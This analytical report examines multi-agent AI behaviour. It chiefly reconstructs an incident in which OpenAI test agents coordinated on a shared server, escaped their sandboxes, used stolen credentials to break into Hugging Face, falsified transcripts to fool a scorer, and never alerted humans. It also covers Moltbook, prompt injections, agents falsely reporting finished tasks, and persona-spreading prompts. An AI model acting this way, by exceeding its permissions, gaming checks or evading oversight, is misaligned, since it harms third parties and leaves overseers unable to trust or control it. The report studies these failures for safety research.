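
Two reports from August 2026 describe the incident. OpenAI wrote one, about the causes and its response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and how they worked together. For this report, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

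### One server behind thousands of separate tests

From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Each agent worked in its own *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

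The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch them from one internal server. Through that server, an agent could see what other agents had fetched and leave text for them to read. Like the shared file system in the Australian study by Reid and colleagues, the server linked the agents before any of them had written a message.

### From one note to an intrusion

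The first note dates from training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent needed a database file it could not reach, so it left a request on the server in case another agent had it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and started to leave their own, and the notes became a message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note on the package server |
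| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–6 | Agents' traffic makes the server unavailable; OpenAI investigates and replaces it, which wipes the board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents build a new board |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posts them to the board |
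| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On July 4, an overloaded shared server caused an outage, and the overload was much like the one the polling agents caused. Staff treated the outage as a security breach and closed the routes that agents had used to gain administrator access. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not recognise at the time that the agents' communication was significant.

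Replacing the server erased the notes, but agents had a new board within about a day of the tests resuming. The internal research model had gone through training while the earlier board existed. If agents learned during that training that leaving notes was useful, the habit was already in the model's weights, and erasing the board could not remove it.

The agent that started the main board in July had an impossible task, because the weakness it had to exploit could not reveal the flag. So it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

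About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used credentials from the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

### A shared mistake about the scorer

The agents could have gotten full marks without attacking anyone. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

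Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. This was partly a correlated failure, since copies of a model read the same paper and drew the same conclusion. It was also an error cascade. When a newcomer arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder shared its notes and said the scorer was strict. Agents could not easily correct the mistake from experience, because each one stopped running after it submitted an answer.

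The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour concluded that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly seeking task solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. The two motives overlap because the same record could contain both an answer and clues about how the scorer would judge it.

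### How the agents divided the work

The newcomer that took over the founder's notes became the main coordinator. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents took the lead once the attack on Hugging Face began, and assigned parts of it to different agents.

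The agents probably found it easier to cooperate because they were copies of the same model. Their messages were often so short that an outsider would have struggled to understand them, but other agents seemed to grasp them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. At least two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, five hours apart. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents copied the second agent's idea.

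The agents also developed rules that let them announce a hold on an action, veto a proposal or name an owner for a shared resource. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

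These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. The rules worked better when a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

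Agents also risked their own tasks to get information for others. Some experiments could crash the agent's sandbox or make its task impossible to finish. The coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer for them. One volunteer announced its experiment and then sent no more messages, and other agents warned against repeating it.

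Many of the agents that volunteered to sacrifice their runs believed they had already lost their chance of passing, because they had seen the flag by an illegitimate route and expected the scorer to notice. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run, but agreed after reasoning that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. Another had first proposed a way to gather information about the scorer, but abandoned its own experiment because it judged the risk of failing its task too high.

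Agents regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. In the games studied by Piche and colleagues, by contrast, other language models learned to be greedy. On ExploitGym, one agent's success did not lower another's score, so the agents had much less reason to compete.

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of what the group was doing. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. Apparently, the same agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first way into the company's systems.

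None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all available transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some judged that reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

The board also affected agents that arrived after its first users had stopped running. A later group rediscovered it and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access, although they had taken no part in the earlier work.

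### Why nearly everyone on the board joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

By July 11, the agents on the board were disproportionately persistent and willing to cheat, so that figure does not mean that nine out of ten AI agents would join an attack if others invited them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 or so on the board were at most about 6% of them. They had usually found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task. An agent that could solve its task in the normal way had little reason to search the package server and find the others.

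The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Selection can't explain all of this increase, because most of these agents were already on the board before the confirmation.

It remains unclear how much of the change was due to social influence, because the discovery gave agents both a new opportunity and an example to follow. An agent working alone might also have attacked Hugging Face if someone had given it working credentials and a reliable method. To separate the two effects, a tester could give some agents only the technical information, and others the same information along with messages from peers who were already using it.

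The agents' written reasoning supports both explanations. In a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the analysis found an interest in the scorer in 97, a direct assignment or division of labour in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. These categories overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check them carefully. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but justified it with "task impossible, peers doing it". Most of the agents seem to have adopted a new method from their peers more than a new goal, since they already wanted to get past the scorer.

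Wijk and colleagues looked only at agents that had used the board, so their data include no comparison group of agents that had equally hard tasks but either did not find the board or ignored it.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its assigned goal. OpenAI also traces the agents' behaviour to training.

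The first cause is *reward hacking*, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs for the internal research model.

The scoring of the July test may have added to the problem. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined it, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian press article from October 2026 relaying a Fortune report. They found that an agent unable to solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If only the grade matters, such an agent has an incentive to cheat, because cheating might earn a passing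 grade and getting caught is graded no worse than admitting failure.

Persistence made agents more likely to try. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

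The habit of communicating probably also came from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and the internal research model had extra training in persistence and collaboration. In rare cases, agents in training improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept separate, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents generalised to other channels from the official tool, because cooperating through it had earned them rewards.

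This account fits the facts, but most of it comes from records, not from experiments that changed one factor at a time. OpenAI tested one factor after the incident. In preliminary experiments, agents were sometimes over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for customers. Neither report describes a similar experiment that removed the impossible tasks or the message board, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

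### What an isolated run would have shown

A properly isolated agent would probably still have tried to cheat, since two agents did so without needing a group. On May 8, four days before the first note, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package server. On May 13, another agent, which had permission to go online, used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file.

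A solo run could therefore have revealed persistence, attempts to get around the sandbox and a willingness to use other people's credentials. But, as with the polling agent, someone would have had to look at the agent's log as well as its score.

It could not have shown what agents can achieve by pooling their discoveries. Suppose an attack takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any particular one. If all these chances are independent, one agent makes all three with probability

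0.005³ = 0.000000125

Among 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is about 1 in 11,400. If the same 700 agents share what they find, each discovery needs to happen only once in the group, and the chance of getting all three is

[1 − (1 − 0.005)⁷⁰⁰]³ ≈ 91%

The numbers are invented, and the calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of sharing. An agent that makes one discovery is probably more likely to make the next, and copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Even so, the calculation shows why 700 isolated failures are weak evidence that 700 agents in contact would fail.

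Some of the agents' experiments only made sense in a group. For example, if an agent ends its own run to learn what happens next, the result is useful only if another agent receives it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They add that it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were without more experiments, and that the group never found a general way past the scorer, which was its original aim.

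One agent alone might have got quite far into Hugging Face. A single agent found the credentials and, the next morning, the first way to read files on the company's servers. But it started looking after the founder of the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and another agent found the way to run commands that let the attack spread.

A test of a single instance would also have missed the influence of peers. A tester could have simulated that influence with a scripted message board, but before May they would have had to imagine such a board. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had found a real one and could have used its messages in such a test.

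The incident is the strongest candidate so far for what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that its members lack. There is good evidence that the group had new abilities but much weaker evidence that it had a new goal, because the board's main projects served something that most of its users had wanted before they arrived.

### What the investigators could examine

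The agents worked under conditions that customers would not normally encounter. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to measure the models' full abilities. The internal research model was unusually persistent, and the agents' assigned tasks required hacking. The incident therefore shows that such a group can form, but not how often one would form among released models doing ordinary work.

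OpenAI also decided what the outside researchers could investigate. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first notes in May and the break-in at OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The seven agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The researchers could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

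Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again when making some drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which the researchers estimate contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

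Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They checked samples by hand and found errors, including one case where an analysing agent failed to point out plainly malicious and deceptive behaviour. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. This bias is less likely to have affected the counts of agents and messages than the explanations of why agents acted. The researchers also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

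## What happens when many autonomous agents use the same open online spaces?

The agents in the Hugging Face incident all came from one company's tests. On an open website, agents can also meet programs that strangers set up, as Wikipedia's bots have for about two decades. Volunteers write these simple programs to repair links, correct spelling or undo vandalism, and the bots edit without a person approving each change.

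*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied Wikipedia's first ten years and found that well-meant bots undid one another's edits, in some cases for years. Each bot followed its own rule and had no way to resolve a conflict with another.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed how much of this was conflict. They examined what the edits did and concluded that most were routine maintenance. For example, suppose page A forwards readers to page B, and an editor moves B's content to page C. One bot then makes A forward to C. If the editor later moves the content back, another bot makes A forward to B again. The second edit undoes the first, although both bots did their jobs correctly.

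Researchers therefore can't distinguish conflict from routine maintenance by counting reversals. Studies of AI agents online have the same problem, because public records show the agents' actions but rarely the reasons for them.

### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, works like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and people can just read. Its agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools and keeps it running continuously.

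An owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook, and the agent registers with a single request to the server. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The file also adds Moltbook to the agent's *heartbeat*, a timer that regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist. The agent then keeps downloading the latest checklist from Moltbook and following it, which means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. At first, agents did this every four hours or more, and from February 5 every half hour. Owners could give their agents different personalities, but all the agents fetched the same checklist.

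*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted the posts from roughly the first week into six themes, including agents' identity and consciousness, software tools, markets and help for people. The press focused mostly on stranger material, such as a religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity.

### Rewards, norms and human-like patterns

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,335 agents for a month and report that they responded to social reward, which on Moltbook means upvotes. For each agent, they found its most upvoted post and calculated

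share after = posts made after that post / all of the agent's posts

The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and about 35% for agents with little.

If upvotes had no effect, an agent's best post would be equally likely to be any of its n posts, and the expected share of posts after it would be (n − 1)/2n. That is 33% for an agent with three posts and just under 50% for one with hundreds. The 35% is about what chance would produce among agents that post little, and only the most popular agents clearly posted more after their best post than chance predicts. Even they may not have been reacting to votes, because their best posts may have come in the first few days, when fewer posts were competing for attention and most of the month was still to come.

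*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reward, finding that feedback did not lead Moltbook's agents to adapt. It also found that interacting did not make the agents more alike.

The evidence on norms comes from a flood of automated messages for creating a cryptocurrency token. These messages made up 57.2% of all posts in the month, with 356,389 on February 9 alone. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood and classed 305 as complaints. Some came from communities the flood had not reached, which the researchers interpret as agents enforcing norms across community boundaries.

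That is about one complaint for every 2,000 token messages. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of norm enforcement in a larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. The posts received 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes. The two studies are compatible if agents objected in writing but rarely used downvotes, the one tool that could have pushed the spam down the feed.

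*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, with 4.2 million posts by 184,909 active agents over eight months. Many patterns matched those of human forums. A few posts attracted enormous discussions while most attracted little, and interest in a post faded about as fast as on Twitter. One difference was that a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion.

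These patterns come from Moltbook data that excludes the 0.8% of posts the researchers judged to be flooded by spam bots. Those posts held about half of all stored comments. The forum also shrank quickly, from nearly 124,000 weekly active agents at its peak to less than a tenth of that.

### The form of a community without its function

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied whether Moltbook served the purposes of a social network and found that it mostly did not. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the author of the post never joined the discussion. In 85.6%, no comment received a reply. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Only 3.3% of interactions between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

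This is partly because most threads were small, with a median of two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments. But larger discussions became wider and hardly any deeper, so long exchanges were rare in both studies.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of the behaviour to Moltbook's instruction files, which the platform changed several times. They compared the forum before and after each change.

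| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Limits on what agents can do in their first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| February 25 | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share marked as spam nearly doubled |
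| About March 1 | A new checklist, which tells agents not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

The researchers conclude that firm limits and checklist steps changed behaviour, while general advice did not. Advice in an earlier file to upvote good posts had little effect. After upvoting became part of the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

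None of these comparisons had a control group, and other events could explain some of the changes. The token flood peaked the day after the limits on new agents took effect. If many of the agents that joined at that time existed only to create tokens, they would have posted without commenting, and first-day actions would have fallen even without the limits. Under the new checklist, agents were also supposed to reply to activity on their own posts first, but the share of threads in which authors took part did not rise in the four days with data.

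### How much did people write?

Moltbook could not reliably check whether an agent or a person had written a post. In its first days, a security flaw let people post as any agent (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*).

Li tried to detect human influence from timing. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at regular intervals, and a person who tells it to post will break the rhythm. Li measured this by

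CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li interprets as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% had a CoV above 1.0, which Li interprets as a sign of human influence, and the rest were in between. These figures exclude authors with fewer than five posts, who make up 82% of all authors.

Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person was involved. Li's two weeks of data include February 5, when Moltbook shortened the heartbeat. An agent that posted every time it woke might have ten gaps of four hours before the change and forty gaps of half an hour after it. Its average gap would be 1.2 hours and the standard deviation 1.4 hours, so its CoV would be 1.17. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced even though nobody had intervened.

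Zerhoudi and colleagues even treat irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 acted irregularly, in bursts too fast for a person. They counted comments as well as posts, so their measure differs slightly from Li's.

Li's main check used an outage in early February, after which every agent needed new login details. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, and Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that the heartbeat-driven agents returned first. Since the owners of both kinds had to log in again, it is unclear which should have returned faster.

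The doubt is most serious for the stories that made Moltbook famous. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with an account classed as autonomous. Three, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, began with irregular accounts. A fourth, agents' habit of writing about "my human", matched wording in Moltbook's own instructions. This does not prove that people wrote the posts, because the timing measure has weaknesses. But nobody has shown that agents started these themes unprompted, so the themes are poor evidence of emergent behaviour.

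The number of people involved is also unclear. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each of 106,916 linked X accounts. Many registered agents never posted, which could explain part of the gap. One person can also open several X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description.

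Human steering would affect the other findings to different degrees. An owner who sees a post do well may tell the agent to write more, which would look like the agent responding to reward. A few dozen annoyed owners could have prompted all 305 complaints about the token flood. De Marzo and colleagues reasonably argue that people could not have directed millions of interactions one by one, so people probably did not directly produce the overall patterns of activity. But a person can start a theme by prompting only the first post.

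Spam scripts run by people could also have exaggerated the lack of conversation. Li found that four accounts, possibly under one operator, wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first period, nearly all on a single day. The response to the checklist in March is harder to attribute to people, because thousands of owners would have had to change their habits in the same week.

### A trial with known agents

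In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers ran the agents themselves, so they knew who had given each instruction. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. They could run commands, install software and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

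Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and took destructive actions on their own systems. Some got into loops that used up computing resources. One agent that was trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

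Two of the failures require more than one agent. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and agents passed defamatory claims to other agents. Most of the rest could happen to a single agent misled by a person. Other agents may have made some of these failures worse, but the trial was exploratory and did not measure that.

The trial also gives a reason to doubt how independent Moltbook's agents were. The laboratory agents could have used their heartbeats to pursue goals on their own, but they rarely did. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty timers were partly to blame, but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after fixing them. If OpenClaw agents seldom start anything unprompted, most posts on Moltbook probably came from the checklist or from owners.

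### Notes that outlast their authors

Agents can also turn a website into a meeting place when nobody intended it as one. Between May 24 and June 22, 2026, agents from OpenAI's tests made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*.

Most of the agents studied were taking a test that required looking up numbers on public statistics sites. After each answer, an agent waited ten to ninety minutes and then got a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. Nobody had asked the agents to help one another, but the wikis accepted edits from inside the sandboxes, so an agent on the fourth question could write down the questions and answers so far, and another agent still on the second could use them.

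A typical agent was active on the wiki for two hours and remembered nothing afterwards. Its pages stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them, so agents could learn from others that had already stopped running.

Agents also picked up the habits they found there. Suppose there are two ways to write something, A and B. Let ρ be the share of A already on a page, a the chance that a newcomer writes A when the page shows only B, and b the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. De Marzo and colleagues model the probability that a newcomer writes A as

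P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

If agents followed only their own habits, the share of A would be H = a / (a + b). Rearranging the formula gives

P − H = (1 − a − b)(ρ − H)

For terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth round, a + b averaged 0.09, so a newcomer's expected choice kept 91% of the tilt earlier writers had given the page. For habits such as capital letters and number formats, a + b averaged 0.28, so 72% of the tilt remained. The first writer's choice had a lasting influence, whether or not it was a good one.

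The data do not record what each agent read. Agents on the same page were usually doing the same task, so some of their similar wording may come from shared weights and similar context rather than from copying. Coined terms are better evidence of copying, since two agents would be unlikely to invent the same term independently.

The researchers used a second model to explain why some pages drew many agents. In this model, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks a line at random from the last 100 edits. The model predicted that 8.4% of pages would attract at least ten agents, and 9.7% did. A few pages can therefore become very popular without any agent preferring them, which is a reason not to read much social meaning into the similar pattern on Moltbook.

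In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs of its own tests in which agents had live internet access. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Some instances used public repositories and accounts that other instances had left behind.

About 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action, but that figure is hard to apply to later runs. If one instance leaves behind an account that another can use, the second starts with an option the first did not have. Repeating the test on the live internet could then give a different rate, even with the same model and task. In a sealed laboratory, the tester can restore the starting conditions before every run.

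### Strangers' agents and partial views

Laboratory teams, like the designers of closed simulated towns, also choose every agent that takes part. But an agent on Moltbook reads text from thousands of agents whose owners it knows nothing about. Li cites the Simula Research Laboratory's finding that 2.6% of Moltbook content contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text to take control of an agent that reads it. If these were spread randomly, an agent that read 100 items would have a 93% chance of meeting at least one.

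The shared checklist was a more concentrated risk because anyone who gained control of that file could have given new instructions to most active agents within half an hour, without their owners knowing.

Owners could inspect their own agents but not the other agents that influenced them. Moltbook's operators could see what agents posted without seeing the private instructions behind the posts. Outside researchers had only the data they could download, and Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of the comments.

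The German wikis had the same problem. The moderator could see pages filling with notes but not the tests the agents were taking. OpenAI ran the tests, but the notes were on someone else's server. Four independent researchers recovered the full record from the wiki's logs, with its operator's help, and published it on September 4, more than ten weeks after the agents stopped editing.

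## What happens when models act in a world their own outputs have changed?

Many agents that reached the German wikis in June 2026 found pages that earlier agents had filled with notes, so the earlier runs had partly created the situation the later ones faced. A *performative effect* is a change in the data or the world that comes from deploying a model, which need not be a language model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

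Testers of predictive models usually assume that the data will look the same after release as before. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define the model's *performative risk* as

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

where the loss is a measure of error. A test before release uses data from a world without the model, or with its predecessor. If people react to the predictions, the test measures error on the wrong distribution.

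### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction t, and people react to it in a way that gives the outcomes a mean of 10 + 0.5t and a variance of 1. Before publication the mean is 10, so 10 looks like the best prediction, with an average squared error of 1, equal to the variance. Publishing it raises the mean to 15 and the average squared error to 5² + 1 = 26.

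The forecaster can then retrain on the new outcomes and publish again.

| Release | Published prediction | Error expected from earlier data | Mean after publication | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 26 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 17.5 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 1 | 18.75 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 1 | 19.38 | 1.39 |
| After many | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The test before each release gives an error of 1 every time, including the first time, when the true error is 26.

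Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the forecasting example, 20 is both stable and optimal.

A stable prediction can differ from the one with the lowest error, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability q, and the prediction makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.2q. The stable prediction is 75%, because the true probability is then also 75%. The prediction with the lowest squared error is about 83%. This overstates the true probability, which rises to only about 77%, but the error is still lower because a coin that lands heads more often is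 easier to predict. If the outcomes were people's choices, a developer who minimised error after release would have an incentive to make people more predictable. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

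Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β is the limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. With squared error in the forecasting example, γ and β are both 2, so ε, which is 0.5, has to be below 1. If the mean were 10 + 1.2t, successive predictions would be 10, 22 and 36.4, and would keep growing. Retraining can also alternate forever when a prediction causes the outcome that makes it wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise.

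These results don't carry over directly to language models. The theorem requires a loss with a single well-defined low point, which large neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which isn't true when a wiki keeps old notes.

A language model's outputs can return to it or reach other models through the environment during a task, through people, or through the training data for later models. All three have occurred outside the laboratory, but most measurements of how these loops affect models come from experiments.

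### Loops within one task

An agent that sees the results of its actions can enter a feedback loop within hours, without any change to its weights. Suppose an agent writes the subject line of a daily newsletter and sees how many readers open it. Readers get used to whatever they saw the day before. If today's line is as alarming as yesterday's, 5% of them open the newsletter. If it is a step more alarming, 6% do, and if it is a step calmer, 4% do.

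An agent that tries to maximise openings will make its subject lines one step more alarming every day. After a month they are thirty steps more alarming, and the newsletter's open rate is still 6%. Each step back towards a calmer style would lose readers. A test that scored only the first subject line would have shown slight exaggeration.

The newsletter example is invented, but Anthropic's agents escalated in a similar way when their instructions were incompatible. Anthropic had also seen such conflicts in real use.

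A tester could find the newsletter loop with one instance by running it for thirty simulated days with readers who get used to alarm. The case is harder when many agents write for the same readers. Those readers get used to the alarm across all the newsletters, so an agent that stays calm loses readers because of what the other agents wrote.

### Personas that people carry between chatbots

People can also carry a model's output to other instances. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a wave of ChatGPT users who began reporting around the start of April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened". Most were talking to GPT-4o. The chatbots often gave themselves names and claimed to be conscious. Users also began to publish *seeds*, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

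In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez traced almost all of these "spiral personas" back to some version of ChatGPT. But users fairly often transferred them to other companies' models, and the chatbot often seemed to have suggested the transfer. This completes a loop without any retraining. A model helps write a seed, a user posts it, another user pastes it into a different model, and that model may help write the next seed.

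How far such a persona spreads depends on R, the average number of new people each poster leads to post seeds. If R is 0.8, a hundred initial posters lead to about 500 posters in total, and the spread dies out. If R is 1.2, the tenth round alone brings about 620 new posters. A tester can paste a seed into one instance and see whether the persona appears, but that doesn't measure R, which also depends on how many people see the seed, try it and post another.

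The word "parasitic" is disputed. A reader replying to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users may think they are giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. *Persona Parasitology*, a later forum post, observes that the language of parasitism had so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the idea would predict. Users' motives matter for deciding how to help them, but they matter much less for whether the loop continues, because seeds that people are more inclined to repost will become more common whatever their reasons.

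The personas are the best example from real use of a loop that runs through people. But most of the evidence is what users chose to post, so it doesn't show what share of users were affected or how many people tried a seed and saw nothing unusual.

### Models that prefer machine-written text

A loop through people can also arise when models make choices that people want to influence. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, had language models choose between two products based on their advertisements, or between two scientific papers based on their abstracts. The two texts in each pair described the same product or paper, but a person had written one and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the other.

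| Who chose | GPT-4's product description | GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53% | 52% |
| People | 28% | 60% |

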